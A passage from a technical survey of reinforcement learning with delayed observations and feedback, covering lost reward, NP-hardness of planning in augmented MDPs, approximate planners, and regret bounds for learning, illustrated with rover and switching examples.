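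Liotet also reports a bound by Walsh and colleagues for such "mildly stochastic" processes. A policy's value in a simplified model, where the likely result always occurs, differs from its value in the real process without a delay by at most γεR_max / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the largest possible value is 10, and the bound is 0.9 if ε = 0.01 but 9 if ε = 0.1, the rover's chance of slipping. The bound covers only the error from ignoring unlikely results and does not depend on d.

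### When one more step of delay matters

In the switching game, the loss grows gradually with delay, and each further step adds less to it than the one before. Chen and colleagues construct a problem in which a single step of delay causes the whole loss.

The problem has two states and two actions. The episode starts in either state with equal probability. The state stays the same through step d + 1 and becomes random afterwards. Only step d + 1 gives a reward, which is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

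With a delay of d, the reading from step 1 arrives at step d + 1, in time for the only decision that affects the reward. The state has not changed since step 1, so the agent picks the right action and earns 1, as it would without a delay. With a delay of d + 1, the reading arrives at step d + 2, which is too late. The agent has to choose without having seen anything, and any action is right with probability one half. The extra step of delay therefore halves the expected reward.

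The proof shows that the average loss over K episodes is at least ½ − √(log(1/δ) / (2K)) with probability 1 − δ, so luck makes little difference to this result when K is large. For 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.46.

The reading in this example arrives too late to be used, though it would still have been correct at step d + 1 if it had arrived by then. In the switching game a reading arrives in time, but the state may have changed since it was taken. Better prediction cannot help the agent in this example, which has seen nothing yet, whereas in the switching game prediction preserves 90 per cent of the return at a delay of one step.

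Delays beyond d + 1 reduce the reward no further, because the agent is already guessing. The reward depends on whether the reading arrives before the decision that needs it, so a system that runs perfectly at one delay may fail at a slightly longer one, and tests at the shorter delay would not reveal the problem.

### Changes that leave the best action the same

Even an unpredictable change does not reduce the reward if the same action remains best. Suppose the rover's latest reading is cell 2, with two "forward" commands in its queue. It is now in cell 4 with probability 0.81, in cell 3 with probability 0.18 and in cell 2 with probability 0.01. "Forward" is the best command in all three cells, so knowing the rover's exact position would not change the choice.

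If the latest reading is cell 3 and the queue is the same, the probabilities are again 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, but for cells 5, 4 and 3. The best command is "stay" in cell 5 and "forward" in the other two, so any single command may be wrong. The delay and the amount of uncertainty are the same in both cases, but an operator's advice to go "forward" from cell 2 would still be good two commands later, while the same advice for cell 3 would not.

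The loss from not knowing the present state when making one decision is

Σ_s b(s | x) max_a Q(s, a) − max_a Σ_s b(s | x) Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s if the agent sees every state from the next step on. This is the same comparison as in I_h, with long-run value in place of immediate reward. It is zero whenever one action is best in every state that the belief allows, however many such states there are.

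An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook this. They calculated the gap for a row of 20 states in which only the two middle states earn a reward. From every state, the first of five actions is likely to move the agent towards the middle, and the other four are likely to move it away. The likely move has probability 0.99 in one version and 0.8 in the other. The gap they report grows with the delay and the randomness, and at the longest constant delay it reaches 0.21 rewards per ten-step episode in the first version and 0.33 in the second.

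The first action is best in every state. An agent that always chooses it and ignores every reading does as well as one that sees everything, so the true gap is zero at every delay in both versions. The reported gaps must come from something else. The setup starts from a random earlier state and a queue of random actions, so the two policies may not have started under the same conditions.

Randomness is also harmless when no later action can respond to it. In a separate proof, Chen and colleagues use a problem in which the agent follows a branching path by fixed rules. Its last choice leads at random to a good state or a bad one, and the agent can't leave either. A delay means the agent sees the outcome later, but the best value stays the same because no action after that point makes a difference.

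Derman and colleagues describe a case in which the agent cannot predict the state but can still tell which action is right. The state is a position that starts at 0 and tends to move further away in whichever direction it has already gone. One action is good far from 0 and the other is good close to it. After a long delay, the agent cannot tell whether the position is to the left or right of 0, but the position is almost certainly far from 0, so the first action is the right choice. They use the example to warn against reducing the belief to a single estimate, because the average of the two possibilities is 0, which would lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

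In this example, a reading of 0 is most useful when it is very recent or very old. One step later the position is still close to 0, and many steps later it is almost certainly far away. Choosing an action is hardest at delays in between, when the position may or may not have moved far enough for the other action to be better.

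## Proofs about the difficulty of planning under a delay

Finding the best policy under a delay can take a great deal of computation, even if the agent knows every probability and reward. Without a delay, planning is fast, meaning that the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. A planner can apply the same methods to the augmented MDP, but that MDP has S × A^d states, a number that grows exponentially with the delay d. Walsh and colleagues proved that in general no much smaller ordinary MDP can replace the augmented one, and that a fast planning method of any kind is unlikely to exist, even one that avoids listing the augmented states.

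### How large the equivalent MDP has to be

In their first theorem, Walsh and colleagues prove that for some delayed MDPs, even the smallest equivalent ordinary MDP has on the order of A^d states. They construct a delayed problem in which the same action can lead to about A^d different distributions over the next state, depending on the queue. In an ordinary MDP with N states, an action can lead to at most N different distributions, one for each state, so the equivalent MDP needs at least as many states as there are distributions.

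Even in a very small problem, the number of states can grow exponentially with the delay. Consider a switch that earns 1 whenever it is on. The command "up" turns it on with probability ½ if it is off, "down" turns it off with probability ½ if it is on, and neither command does anything else. If the last reading was "off", the command queues (down, down), (up, down), (down, up) and (up, up) leave the switch on with probability 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. Longer queues of the same length also give different probabilities, so a delay of ten steps produces 1,024 of them. Each queue therefore has a different expected reward, and an ordinary MDP needs a separate state for each.

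Planning for the switch is nevertheless trivial, because "up" is always the best command. The theorem is about the size of one representation of the problem, and a problem with a large representation may still have an easy solution.

### Why no fast method is likely

The second theorem, which applies to every possible method, is that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for everything in NP. The conjecture that no such algorithm exists, known as P ≠ NP, remains open, although Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI systems have proved an algebraic counterpart of it.

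To fit this definition, Walsh and colleagues turn planning into the yes-or-no question of whether a given delayed MDP, starting from a given augmented state, has a policy with a value of at least a given number θ. This change loses little. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* that computing the best value answers the question immediately, and that a fast method for answering the question can be used to narrow down the best value by trying different values of θ.

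The proof shows that a fast planner for delayed problems could also plan quickly for an agent that sees nothing. This blind agent knows its starting state and has to choose k actions without any readings. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) list blind planning as NP-complete in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*.

Walsh and colleagues turn a blind problem with S states and k steps into a delayed one by setting the delay to k and putting k dummy states at the start. The agent passes through these regardless of the commands in its initial queue. They then make a separate copy of the S original states for each of the k steps and add a final state with no reward. While the agent makes its k real choices, it receives readings only of dummy states, and the first reading of a real state arrives after the last choice. Dividing the reward at step t by γ^t cancels the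 discounting, so a policy reaches θ in the new problem only if a blind plan reaches it in the old one. The new problem has k + kS + 1 states, which is 71 for six original states and ten steps, so the conversion takes little time.

Walsh and colleagues mention a more complicated proof that the problem stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in it are small, so the difficulty doesn't come from the very large later rewards that dividing by γ^t produces. They published the results again in a journal version, *Learning and planning in environments with delayed feedback* (2009).

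Blind planning is hard because one list of actions has to suit every situation the agent might be in. Consider a game with two yes-or-no answers, x and y, and three conditions:

- x is yes or y is yes
- x is no or y is yes
- x is yes or y is no

A random draw selects one of three conditions. The agent announces x, then y, and earns 1 if the selected condition holds. An agent that sees the draw can always win, since each condition can be met by itself. An agent that doesn't see the draw can guarantee a win only by answering "yes, yes", the one pair that meets all three conditions. If we add a fourth condition, "x is no or y is no", no pair meets them all, and the best an agent can do without seeing the draw is win three times out of four.

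With n answers there are 2ⁿ possible lists. When each condition mentions three answers, deciding whether any list meets every condition is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Bovy and colleagues describe how to convert it into blind planning. The draw is the only random event in the game, and every action after it has a fixed effect. So a single random event can make planning hard if the agent learns the outcome too late.

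In the theorem, the delay d can grow with the rest of the problem. If d is always three, the augmented MDP has S × A³ states, so planning takes polynomial time. A fixed delay can still make planning impractical, because 20 states, 5 actions and a delay of ten steps give about 195 million augmented states.

Planning can be harder for an agent with look-ahead than for one with delayed observations. Pla and colleagues study an agent that knows, before it acts, where every sequence of ℓ actions would take it. They prove that planning takes polynomial time for ℓ = 1 but is NP-hard for ℓ = 2, even though ℓ is fixed. Look-ahead augments the state with the outcome of every sequence the agent could choose, whereas a delay augments it only with the commands the agent has already chosen. With six cells and two commands, a two-step look-ahead gives up to 6⁷ = 279,936 augmented states, compared with 24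 for a two-step delay. The extra information cannot lower the best achievable reward, but working out how to use it takes more computation.

### Settling for an approximate answer

In some problems, planning is much easier if the planner accepts a policy that is close to optimal. Bovy and colleagues consider an agent that sees its current state with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise sees nothing. They prove that exact planning is still NP-hard, because the agent may never see its state and the best policy needs an optimal blind plan for that case. But if the agent sees its state with probability one half at each step, the chance of ten steps in a row without seeing it is less than one in a thousand, so a planner that tolerates small errors can often ignore that possibility.

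Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, prove a more general result of this kind. They assume that a guess based only on the current observation identifies the present state with probability at least ρ, whatever that state is. Approximate planning then takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Over enough recent steps, at least one guess was almost certainly right. The planner cannot identify which one, but it can keep a probability for each possibility and plan with these probabilities instead of the full history. The result covers a case that Burago, De Rougemont and Slissenko (1996) studied in *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes*. In that case, each observation fits at most m states, so a random guess among them is right with probability at least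 1/m.

A late reading need not meet this condition. It identifies an old state exactly, but the present state may have become unpredictable since. If the delay is as long as the episode, the agent is blind, and Burago and colleagues proved that even a very weak approximation is NP-hard for blind agents. Lee and Jamieson restate the result for a problem with n states and n steps, where it is NP-hard even to tell whether the best value is 1 or less than e^(−√n). For n = 100, that threshold is about 0.00005.

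Repeating the game above shows how such a wide gap can arise. In a 20-round version, each round has a new draw, and the agent earns 1 only if it wins every round. With the three conditions, a blind agent can answer "yes, yes" every time and always earn 1. With all four, it wins each round with probability at most 3/4, and all 20 with probability at most about 0.003. A planner that could estimate the value even roughly enough to distinguish these two cases could also determine whether one list of answers meets every condition.

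NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, but it does not rule out one whose running time is between polynomial and exponential. Lee and Jamieson therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the exponential computing time of their own algorithm is the best one can hope for. The difficulty is also only computational, because the amount of experience their algorithm needs does not grow exponentially with the delay.

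Restricting the search to simpler policies does not avoid the problem either. Dobson and colleagues cite a 2000 proof by Mundhenk and others that finding the best policy based only on the current observation is NP-hard when the agent sees its state only partially. For partially observable problems in general, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that a designer has to choose between efficient computation and a guarantee of coming within a fixed amount or factor of the best policy.

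### How many rounds policy iteration takes

*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* analyses one particular method, policy iteration, on the augmented MDP. The method starts with any policy and calculates its value in every state. It then switches each state to the action that looks best according to those values, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Derman and colleagues prove that it finishes after at most

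S × A^d × (A − 1) × ⌈log(1/(1 − γ)) / log(1/γ)⌉

rounds, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The last factor is the number of rounds within which at least one inferior action must drop out for good, and the others count the inferior actions. With γ = 0.9 this factor is 22, so the limit for the rover is 528 rounds at a delay of two steps and 135,168 at a delay of ten. These figures count rounds, not computing time. Every round also has to calculate a value for all S × A^d augmented states.

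Derman and colleagues also state a lower bound on the order of S × A^d rounds, but their proof doesn't establish it for delayed problems. The proof uses a row of states with two actions, where "up" leads to the next state and "down" leads to a dead end. Only "up" in the last state earns a reward. If the initial policy is "down" everywhere, each round corrects one state, starting with the last, so the number of rounds is about the number of states. They then replace the number of states with the size of the augmented MDP.

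However, an augmented MDP has a special structure, and the row of states is not an augmented MDP with S × A^d states. Adding a delay to the row also does not multiply the number of rounds by A^d. If the queue contains a "down", the agent is heading for the dead end and its new command makes no difference. Only queues made up entirely of "up" matter, and policy iteration corrects those in no more rounds than without the delay. The upper bound is sound, but it does not show that policy iteration ever takes that long.

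### Planning as if the likeliest thing always happened

Since no fast method is likely to work for every delayed problem, Walsh and colleagues looked for one that works when transitions are nearly predictable. Their algorithm, Model Based Simulation, predicts the present state and never builds the augmented MDP:

1. For every state and action, keep the likeliest next state and ignore all the others.
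2. Solve the resulting MDP, which has S states, no randomness and no delay, to get a best action for each state.
3. Start from the last observed state and apply the queued actions in order, using the transitions kept in step 1.
4. Take the action that step 2 recommends for the state reached.

The planner carries out the first two steps once and repeats the other two before each action. For the original rover, the most likely result of "forward" is to move one cell, and the algorithm sends the same commands as in the earlier table of a six-step episode. Each prediction starts from the newest reading, so a slip affects only the time steps before the agent learns of it.

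The slowest part is solving the simplified MDP, which takes on the order of SA + S³ operations. A longer delay adds only a few more transitions to look up in step 3. If the real transitions are deterministic and there are finitely many states, the simplified MDP is the real one and the resulting policy is exactly optimal. The agent then knows a past state for certain and can calculate everything that followed, so this does not contradict the hardness result.

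If transitions are only nearly deterministic, the theorem by Walsh and colleagues from the previous section limits the error in the value calculated in step 2. With δ instead of ε for the largest probability of an unlikely result, the bound is

γδR_max / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the largest possible value is 20. The bound is 3.8 at δ = 0.01 and 19 at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.3 it is 114, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 20. The bound is informative only when δ is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.053 here. When γ is close to 1, transitions must therefore be nearly certain for the bound to be informative.

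The theorem bounds only the error in the predicted value. But the same reasoning applies to the value of any fixed policy, so the reward that the agent loses by following the policy is at most twice the bound, or 7.6 at δ = 0.01.

The bound does not contain d, even though predictions get worse over time, because value is counted from the last observed state onwards, as in the augmented MDP. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step while it runs and break down permanently with probability 0.01 per step. The latest reading is 100 steps old and shows the machine running. In the simplified model the machine never breaks, so its value is 20. Its true value at the time of the reading was 16.8, so the error of 3.2 is within the bound. Its expected value now is only 6.2, because it has probably broken down since the reading, and the error is almost 14.

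The guarantee on the policy weakens with delay for the same reason. A new action cannot affect the d rewards before it, so a loss of 7.6 counted from the last reading can be a loss of 7.6/γ^d counted from the present. This is 12.7 at a delay of ten steps and more than 20 at a delay of twenty, where the guarantee no longer limits the loss.

For continuous quantities such as position and speed, Walsh and colleagues use the expected result of each action instead of the most likely one. They assume that random disturbances never exceed Δ in one step and that, for the same queue of actions, the optimal value changes by at most C per unit of distance between last observed states. The error is then at most 2γCΔ/(1 − γ), plus the error from solving the continuous problem approximately. With γ = 0.95, C = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the first part is 0.38. The assumption about C fails at the edge of a pit, where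 a difference of one centimetre can determine whether a rover keeps earning rewards or falls in and never earns any again.

### What a single predicted state leaves out

Following the most likely result at each step does not always lead to the most likely present state. Suppose an action leads to state B with probability 0.4 and to C or D with probability 0.3 each. The next action leads from B to F, and from both C and D to E. Model Based Simulation predicts F, because it follows the most likely first result, B, but the agent is in E with probability 0.6. This cannot happen if the probability that every step has its most likely result is above one half, as it is when δ and d are small.

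Even a correct prediction of the most likely state omits how probable the other states are and what the chosen action would do in them. Using the long-run values Q(s, a) from the previous section, an agent that predicts a single state ŝ picks the action with the highest Q(ŝ, a), while an agent that uses the whole belief b picks the action with the highest average, Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a). These actions can differ when a mistake reduces long-run value much more in one state than in another.

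The rover is now on a slope, where "forward" moves it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The rock is still in cell 5, the pit in cell 6, and γ = 0.9. The delay is one step, the last reading is cell 3, and one "forward" is in the queue, so the rover is in cell 4 with probability 0.8 and in cell 5 with probability 0.2.

| Command | Value if in cell 4 | Value if in cell 5 | Average over the belief | Chance of ending in the pit |
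|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 7.20 | 1.00 | 5.96 | 36% |
| stay | 6.48 | 10.00 | 7.18 | 16% |

Model Based Simulation predicts cell 4 and sends "forward", but "stay" is the better action under the whole belief. If the rover is in cell 4, waiting loses only 0.72, and the next reading will show that it should go on. If it is already in cell 5, "forward" takes it straight into the pit and loses 9.

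The rover should therefore send "forward" only if the probability that it is in cell 4 is above 9 / (9 + 0.72), or about 93 per cent. The same limit applies to late advice. An operator who says "forward" after seeing a picture of the rover in cell 4 is right for cell 4, but an 80 per cent chance that the rover is still there is too low to act on the advice.

When all possible mistakes are equally bad, as in the two-state switching game, the agent needs to know only the most likely state. That is also enough in the example where the position drifts away from 0, although Derman and colleagues list the most likely state among the estimates that would fail there. Only the average fails in that example, and the continuous form of Model Based Simulation would fail the same way because the expected movement from 0 is zero at every step.

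Yao, Florescu and Lee, in *Control in Stochastic Environment with Delays*, plan with the range of possible outcomes, which also lets the agent account for risk. Their method still finds the optimal policy when transitions are deterministic. On a gentler slope, where the rover moves two cells only 5 per cent of the time, "forward" has a higher average value than waiting, 8.17 against 7.81. But it also doubles the chance of ending in the pit, from about 5 to 10 per cent, and an operator with only one rover might prefer to wait. A method that predicts only cell 4 cannot represent that preference.

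Averaging Q over the belief takes little computation, needing only the solution of the undelayed MDP and d updates of the belief. Because it takes so little, it cannot always find the best policy unless P = NP. It can fail in the game with three conditions. When the agent chooses x, the values are calculated as if it will see the selected condition before choosing y. An agent that saw the condition could always win, so both values of x look equally good, and the agent may well choose "no". It then has to choose y without having seen the condition and wins with probability 2/3, although "yes, yes" was certain to win.

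## Proofs about learning when the state is seen late

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn them from experience. The experience it needs grows only polynomially with the delay and the number of states and actions in the original MDP. The augmented MDP has S × A^d states, but the agent does not have to try each of them many times.

A late reading is as good as a fresh one for learning. A reading that shows "forward" took the rover from cell 3 to cell 4 may be too old to steer by, but it still correctly shows what "forward" does in cell 3.

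### One reading informs many queues

When the rover moves from one augmented state to the next, the queue shifts by a rule the agent already knows. Only the new reading is uncertain, and its probabilities depend only on the last observed state and the oldest command in the queue.

When a reading shows where "forward" led from cell 3, the rover therefore learns something about every augmented state that begins with cell 3 and "forward". At a delay of ten steps, there are 2⁹ = 512 such states. The rover has to learn about only 12 pairs of cell and command instead of 6,144 augmented states.

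Walsh and colleagues compared two ways of learning. A naive learner runs a standard algorithm on the augmented states and needs experience of every action queue, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the delay. A compact learner estimates the one-step transitions and plans in an augmented MDP built from them. It needs only a polynomial amount of data, but planning is still NP-hard.

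### Three bounds on the experience needed

The earliest of the three is a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct". *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) defines this as a limit, which holds with high probability, on the number of steps at which the learner is not near-optimal. Lee and Jamieson give the bound from *Learning and planning in environments with delayed feedback* as

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

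leaving out logarithmic factors. Here ε is the largest shortfall in value that still counts as near-optimal.

Walsh and colleagues suggest combining the compact learner with an exploration method, R-max. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009), R-max is one of several methods that need only polynomially many samples. It treats a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it often enough, and plans as if an unknown pair gave the largest possible reward forever. The agent then either earns a near-optimal reward or is likely to reach an unknown pair soon. Since there are only S × A pairs, the agent can't keep reaching unknown ones for long.

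The delay does not appear in the bound, but the bound is still very large. With 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), it is two billion steps.

Chen and colleagues proved a bound on regret for random delays whose probabilities the learner does not know. Without logarithms and a term that hardly grows with the number of episodes, it is

H^(3/2) D_max^(5/2) √(SAK).

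Because total regret grows with √K, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The numbers of states and actions affect the bound as they do without a delay. The power of D_max comes from three parts of the proof. The number of possible queues contributes √D_max. The agent may rely on one reading for up to D_max steps, and the proof counts the uncertainty at each step, which contributes a factor of D_max. The agent must also learn the probability of each gap between arrivals, which contributes another factor of D_max.

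They also proved a lower bound that contains √D, but it does not support their conclusion that longer delays make learning harder. In the problem they used, the agent can wait up to D steps before setting out along the branching path described earlier. One combination of waiting time, path and action is slightly more likely to succeed than the rest, and the learner has to find it. An agent that saw every state immediately would have to search through the same waiting times, so the √D comes from the waiting rather than the delay.

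Lee and Jamieson reduced the upper bound to

H√(D_max SAK),

again without logarithms and smaller terms. This improves on the earlier bound by a factor of √H × D_max², which is 1,000 for an episode of 100 steps with a delay of ten. They also proved a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic and constant factors, this time with a problem in which the delay itself causes the difficulty.

### How the 2026 algorithm learns

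Lee and Jamieson's algorithm combines the augmented MDP with optimism, the principle R-max uses. Like Chen and colleagues, Lee and Jamieson assume that the learner knows the rewards and only has to learn the probabilities.

1. Set up the augmented MDP, with the last observed state, the queue and the time since the last arrival as its state.
2. Before each episode, estimate the transition probabilities for every state-action pair from all earlier episodes. If "forward" worked 44 times out of 50 in cell 3, the estimate is 0.88 whatever the rest of the queue contains.
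3. Add a bonus to the estimated value of each pair, which is larger the fewer times the agent has tried it.
4. Start at the last step of the episode and work backwards, choosing the action with the highest estimated value in each augmented state. Follow the resulting policy for one episode, then add the new data.

The bonus for a pair that the agent has tried N times is

(20/3) √(vℓ/N) + (400/9) Hℓ/N,

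where v is the variance of the value of the next augmented state under the estimated probabilities, and ℓ is a logarithmic term that grows with the delay. The algorithm never lets an estimated value exceed H, the most that an episode can pay.

The bonus makes it very likely that no value is underestimated. If the policy then earns as much as estimated, it is optimal and has no regret. If it earns less, it must have used pairs with large bonuses, and each use shrinks those bonuses.

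The saving of √H comes from the variance in the formula. If all the possible next states are worth about the same, errors in their probabilities hardly matter and the bonus can be small. The variances over an episode add up to at most H² on average, whereas a worst-case bound would allow H² for each of the H steps.

The constants are too large for the formula to be practical. With 20 states, 5 actions, a constant delay of four, 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and a 5 per cent chance of failure, ℓ is about 37. The second part of the bonus alone is then at least H until the agent has tried a state-action pair about 1,600 times. Until then, the algorithm treats the pair as if it led to the best possible result. Trying all 100 pairs about 1,600 times each takes the equivalent of more than 1,600 full episodes.

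If the learner doesn't know the delay probabilities, it estimates those too. Suppose 50 past gaps lasted at least two steps and 20 of them lasted exactly two. When two steps have passed since the last arrival, the learner estimates a 0.4 chance that a reading comes now. The learner must be told the true gaps at the end of each episode, since it cannot always infer them. Estimating the delay probabilities adds regret of order H√(Δ_max SAK), where Δ_max is the longest possible gap. This extra regret can exceed the main term only if the branching factor B is smaller than Δ_max.

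### Why the bound grows with the delay, and why it stops

The agent has to use the same data for every queue. Suppose it has tried an action 100 times in some state and uses the results to estimate the average value of the next state. If the possible next states have fixed values between 0 and 1, the estimate is within 0.14 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. But a state's value depends on the commands still in the queue, so each queue has a different average to estimate. The more queues there are, the more likely the 100 results are to give a bad estimate for at least one of them.

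To be 95 per cent sure about all M queues at once, the proof divides the 5 per cent chance of failure among them. A standard inequality then gives a margin of error of

√(log(2M/0.05) / (2N)).

With 5 actions and a delay of 4, there are 625 queues and the margin for N = 100 is 0.23. Raising the delay to 16 gives about 150 billion queues and a margin of 0.38. In general, the number of queues M is A^D_max. Its logarithm is D_max × log A, so the margin grows roughly with √D_max.

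Another way to get every average right is to estimate the probability of each next state accurately. The rover's "forward" has two possible results. If the estimated chance of slipping is within 0.02 of the true one, every average is within 0.02 times the difference between the two values, however many queues there are. With B possible next states, the margin grows with √B instead of √D_max. Lee and Jamieson's algorithm uses whichever margin is smaller, so B can replace D_max in the bound when B is smaller. The agent has to know B or an upper limit on it. For the rover, B is two, so the bound hardly grows with the delay.

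This casts doubt on how Chen and colleagues interpret one of their simulations. They ran their algorithm on the row of 20 states from the section on lost reward, with constant delays of up to two steps and random delays of up to three. Regret rose with the delay, which they took as support for their bound. But each state in the row leads only to its neighbours, so B is two here as well. The rise may instead come from their algorithm, because its bonus is proportional to √D_max, which makes the learner explore for longer under a longer delay whether or not the problem requires it.

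The bound is also smaller if only some state-action pairs lead to long delays. Suppose 10 of the 100 pairs can lead to delays of up to 16 steps, the other 90 lead to delays of at most 1 step, and B is at least 16. The factor D_max × S × A = 1,600 then becomes 10 × 16 + 90 × 1 = 250, which makes the bound about 2.5 times smaller. The learner doesn't need to know which pairs cause the long delays.

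Lee and Jamieson prove all this for a wider class of problems, in which one part of the state follows known rules and the other part has to be learned. The bound depends on the size of the known part only through its logarithm, which is about 14 for a million possible values.

### A game that a delay makes harder to learn

The lower bound uses a quiz-like problem. The agent chooses a machine from a set whose size is proportional to S × A. The machine secretly picks one of D questions, all equally likely, and then picks "yes" or "no" as the correct answer. Each question has its own fixed probability of "yes". The agent must answer all D questions before it sees which one the machine picked. If its answer to that question is correct, it earns 1 at every remaining step of the episode; otherwise it earns nothing.

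Without a delay, the agent sees the question and the correct answer in time and always wins, so it has nothing to learn. With a delay, its best strategy is to give the more likely answer to each question. If a machine has two questions with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, answering "yes" to the first and "no" to the second wins with probability (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

The learner must find the machine with the highest probability of winning, but each play reveals the answer to only one question. Suppose one machine is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to every question, while another always answers "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest. The best answers win half the time on the first machine and every time on the second. After one play of each question, both machines have produced about as many "yes" as "no" answers, so the learner can tell them apart only by playing the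 same question repeatedly.

Estimating a machine's probability of winning to within ε therefore takes at least on the order of D/(ε² log D) plays. Finding the best machine leads to regret of at least order H√(DSAK / log D).

In the theorem, the size of the problem limits D, which is the smallest of D_max, H/4, B/2 and S/4 − 1 and must exceed an unspecified constant. With 20 states, S/4 − 1 is four, so the theorem does not prove that regret must keep growing once the delay exceeds four.

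### Little extra experience, but far more computation

The next table shows how experience and computation grow with the delay for 20 states and 5 actions, if B is at least 16. The last two columns leave out logarithms and compare each delay with a delay of 4.

| Delay | Augmented states | Regret bound | Episodes for the same average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.7 times | half as many |
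| 4 | 12,500 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 7.8 million | 1.4 times | twice as many |
| 16 | 3 × 10¹² | 2 times | four times as many |

Raising the delay from four to sixteen doubles the regret bound but multiplies the number of augmented states by more than 200 million. The increase in regret is smaller still when the logarithms are included. In the earlier example with 10,000 episodes, ℓ rises from about 37 to 60, which increases the main part of the bound by about 28 per cent.

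The algorithm's computing time remains exponential in the delay, because it plans over all the augmented states before each episode. At a delay of sixteen, a computer that handled a billion of these states per second would need about 50 minutes to plan for one step, or about three and a half days for an episode of 100 steps.

A small regret also doesn't mean a large reward, because regret leaves out the reward lost to the delay itself. In the two-state switching game, an agent that follows the best rule for a delay of ten steps has no regret, although it is right only 55 per cent of the time. A longer delay can even eliminate regret. In the problem where one extra step of delay halves the reward, that step makes every policy equally good, so every learner has zero regret.

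### Observations that never arrive

Chen and colleagues also consider a setting where each reading arrives at once with probability at least λ and is otherwise lost for good, and the agent knows when one is missing. Lost readings can hurt the agent's choice of actions less than delayed ones, because each reading that arrives shows the present state and empties the queue of actions whose effects the agent hasn't seen. An agent that loses half its readings still sees its present state half the time, while an agent with a constant delay of one step never sees it after the start.

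For learning, a lost reading is worse than a late one. If the readings are only late, the learner can wait until the end of the episode, when it has the state before and after every action. Suppose instead that the rover is in cell 3 and sends "forward" twice. The reading after the first command is lost, and the reading after the second shows cell 4. One of the commands failed, but the rover cannot determine whether its wheels slipped in cell 3 or in cell 4.

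Their first algorithm for this case learns only from transitions with a reading at both ends. If half the readings arrive, that is a quarter of all transitions, and if a tenth arrive, it is one in a hundred. The main term of their regret bound is

⌈1 / (−log(1 − λ²))⌉ √(H³S²AK),

without logarithms. The factor in front is 4 when λ is one half and 100 when it is one tenth. These factors look too large, since a quarter of the data should make the margins of error only twice as wide, and a hundredth of the data ten times as wide.

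A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the recorded transitions are representative of the unrecorded ones, but an agent may act differently when it can't see. Suppose a ball is in the left or the right box with equal probability, and half the time the agent sees which box it is in. Opening the box with the ball earns 0.1 and then always leads to a prize of 1. Opening the other box leads to nothing. The agent can also press a button, which leads to the prize with probability 0.9 wherever the ball is. The agent knows the rewards but has to learn which actions lead to the prize.

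When the agent sees the ball, it opens that box, because 1.1 is more than any other action could be worth. It therefore never records what happens after it opens the wrong box, so under its optimistic estimate that box still leads to the prize too. When it cannot see the ball, opening a box seems worth at least 1.05, and pressing the button at most 1. So it always opens a box and earns 0.55 on average, although the button would earn 0.9. It loses 0.35 in half of all episodes, so its regret grows in proportion to K and eventually exceeds the bound.

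The unrecorded episodes would have corrected the mistake, since opening a box without seeing the ball led to nothing half the time. Chen and colleagues' second algorithm uses such data. It estimates where each whole queue of actions leads from the last state the agent saw, so it has to learn about each queue separately, which a learner with late readings can avoid.

They prove that this is still efficient if long gaps are rare enough. After m missing readings in a row, there are on the order of A^m queues to learn about, but the probability of such a run is at most (1 − λ)^m. With 5 actions, the product of the two shrinks as m grows if more than 80 per cent of readings arrive. The regret is then of the order of H⁴√(SAK) once K is large enough, which means about 64 million episodes with 20 states and 96 per cent of readings arriving. They suspect that the difficulty of the problem really does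 change at the threshold of 1 − 1/A, but they leave this open.

In some problems the agent can influence whether it sees the state. A doctor, for example, can choose between a risky test that gives accurate information and a safer one that shows little. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, give each action a its own probability β(a) of revealing the next state. The long-run value of an action is then the expected reward now plus γ times

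β(a) × (value if the agent sees the next state) + (1 − β(a)) × (value if the queue grows by one action).

An action with a low immediate reward can therefore be the best choice because it shows the agent where it is.

To avoid learning about each queue separately, they assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action (d is not the delay here). Each action then has one matrix that describes how it changes the expected features, and multiplying the matrices for the actions in a queue gives the effect of the whole queue. If the learner estimates these effects well enough, its regret relative to the best policy with the same chances to observe is of order √(d³K / (1 − γ)³). This matches the known rate for such problems when the agent sees every state. The result also covers a plain table of states and actions, with one feature for each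 pair, but the bound is much weaker there. With 20 states and 5 actions, √(d³) is 1,000, whereas √(SA) in the bounds for late readings is 10.

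## Proofs about learning when only the feedback is late

Late feedback reduces reward only because it delays improvements to the learner's policy. The size of the reduction depends largely on whether the feedback still describes the problem when it arrives.

### Problems with a single state

A bandit problem has one state, so only the actions and their rewards matter. Suppose a website chooses one of 100 adverts for each of 10,000 visitors and finds out 24 visitors later whether the advert led to a purchase. Each visitor counts as an episode of one step, so A = 100, K = 10,000 and d = 24.

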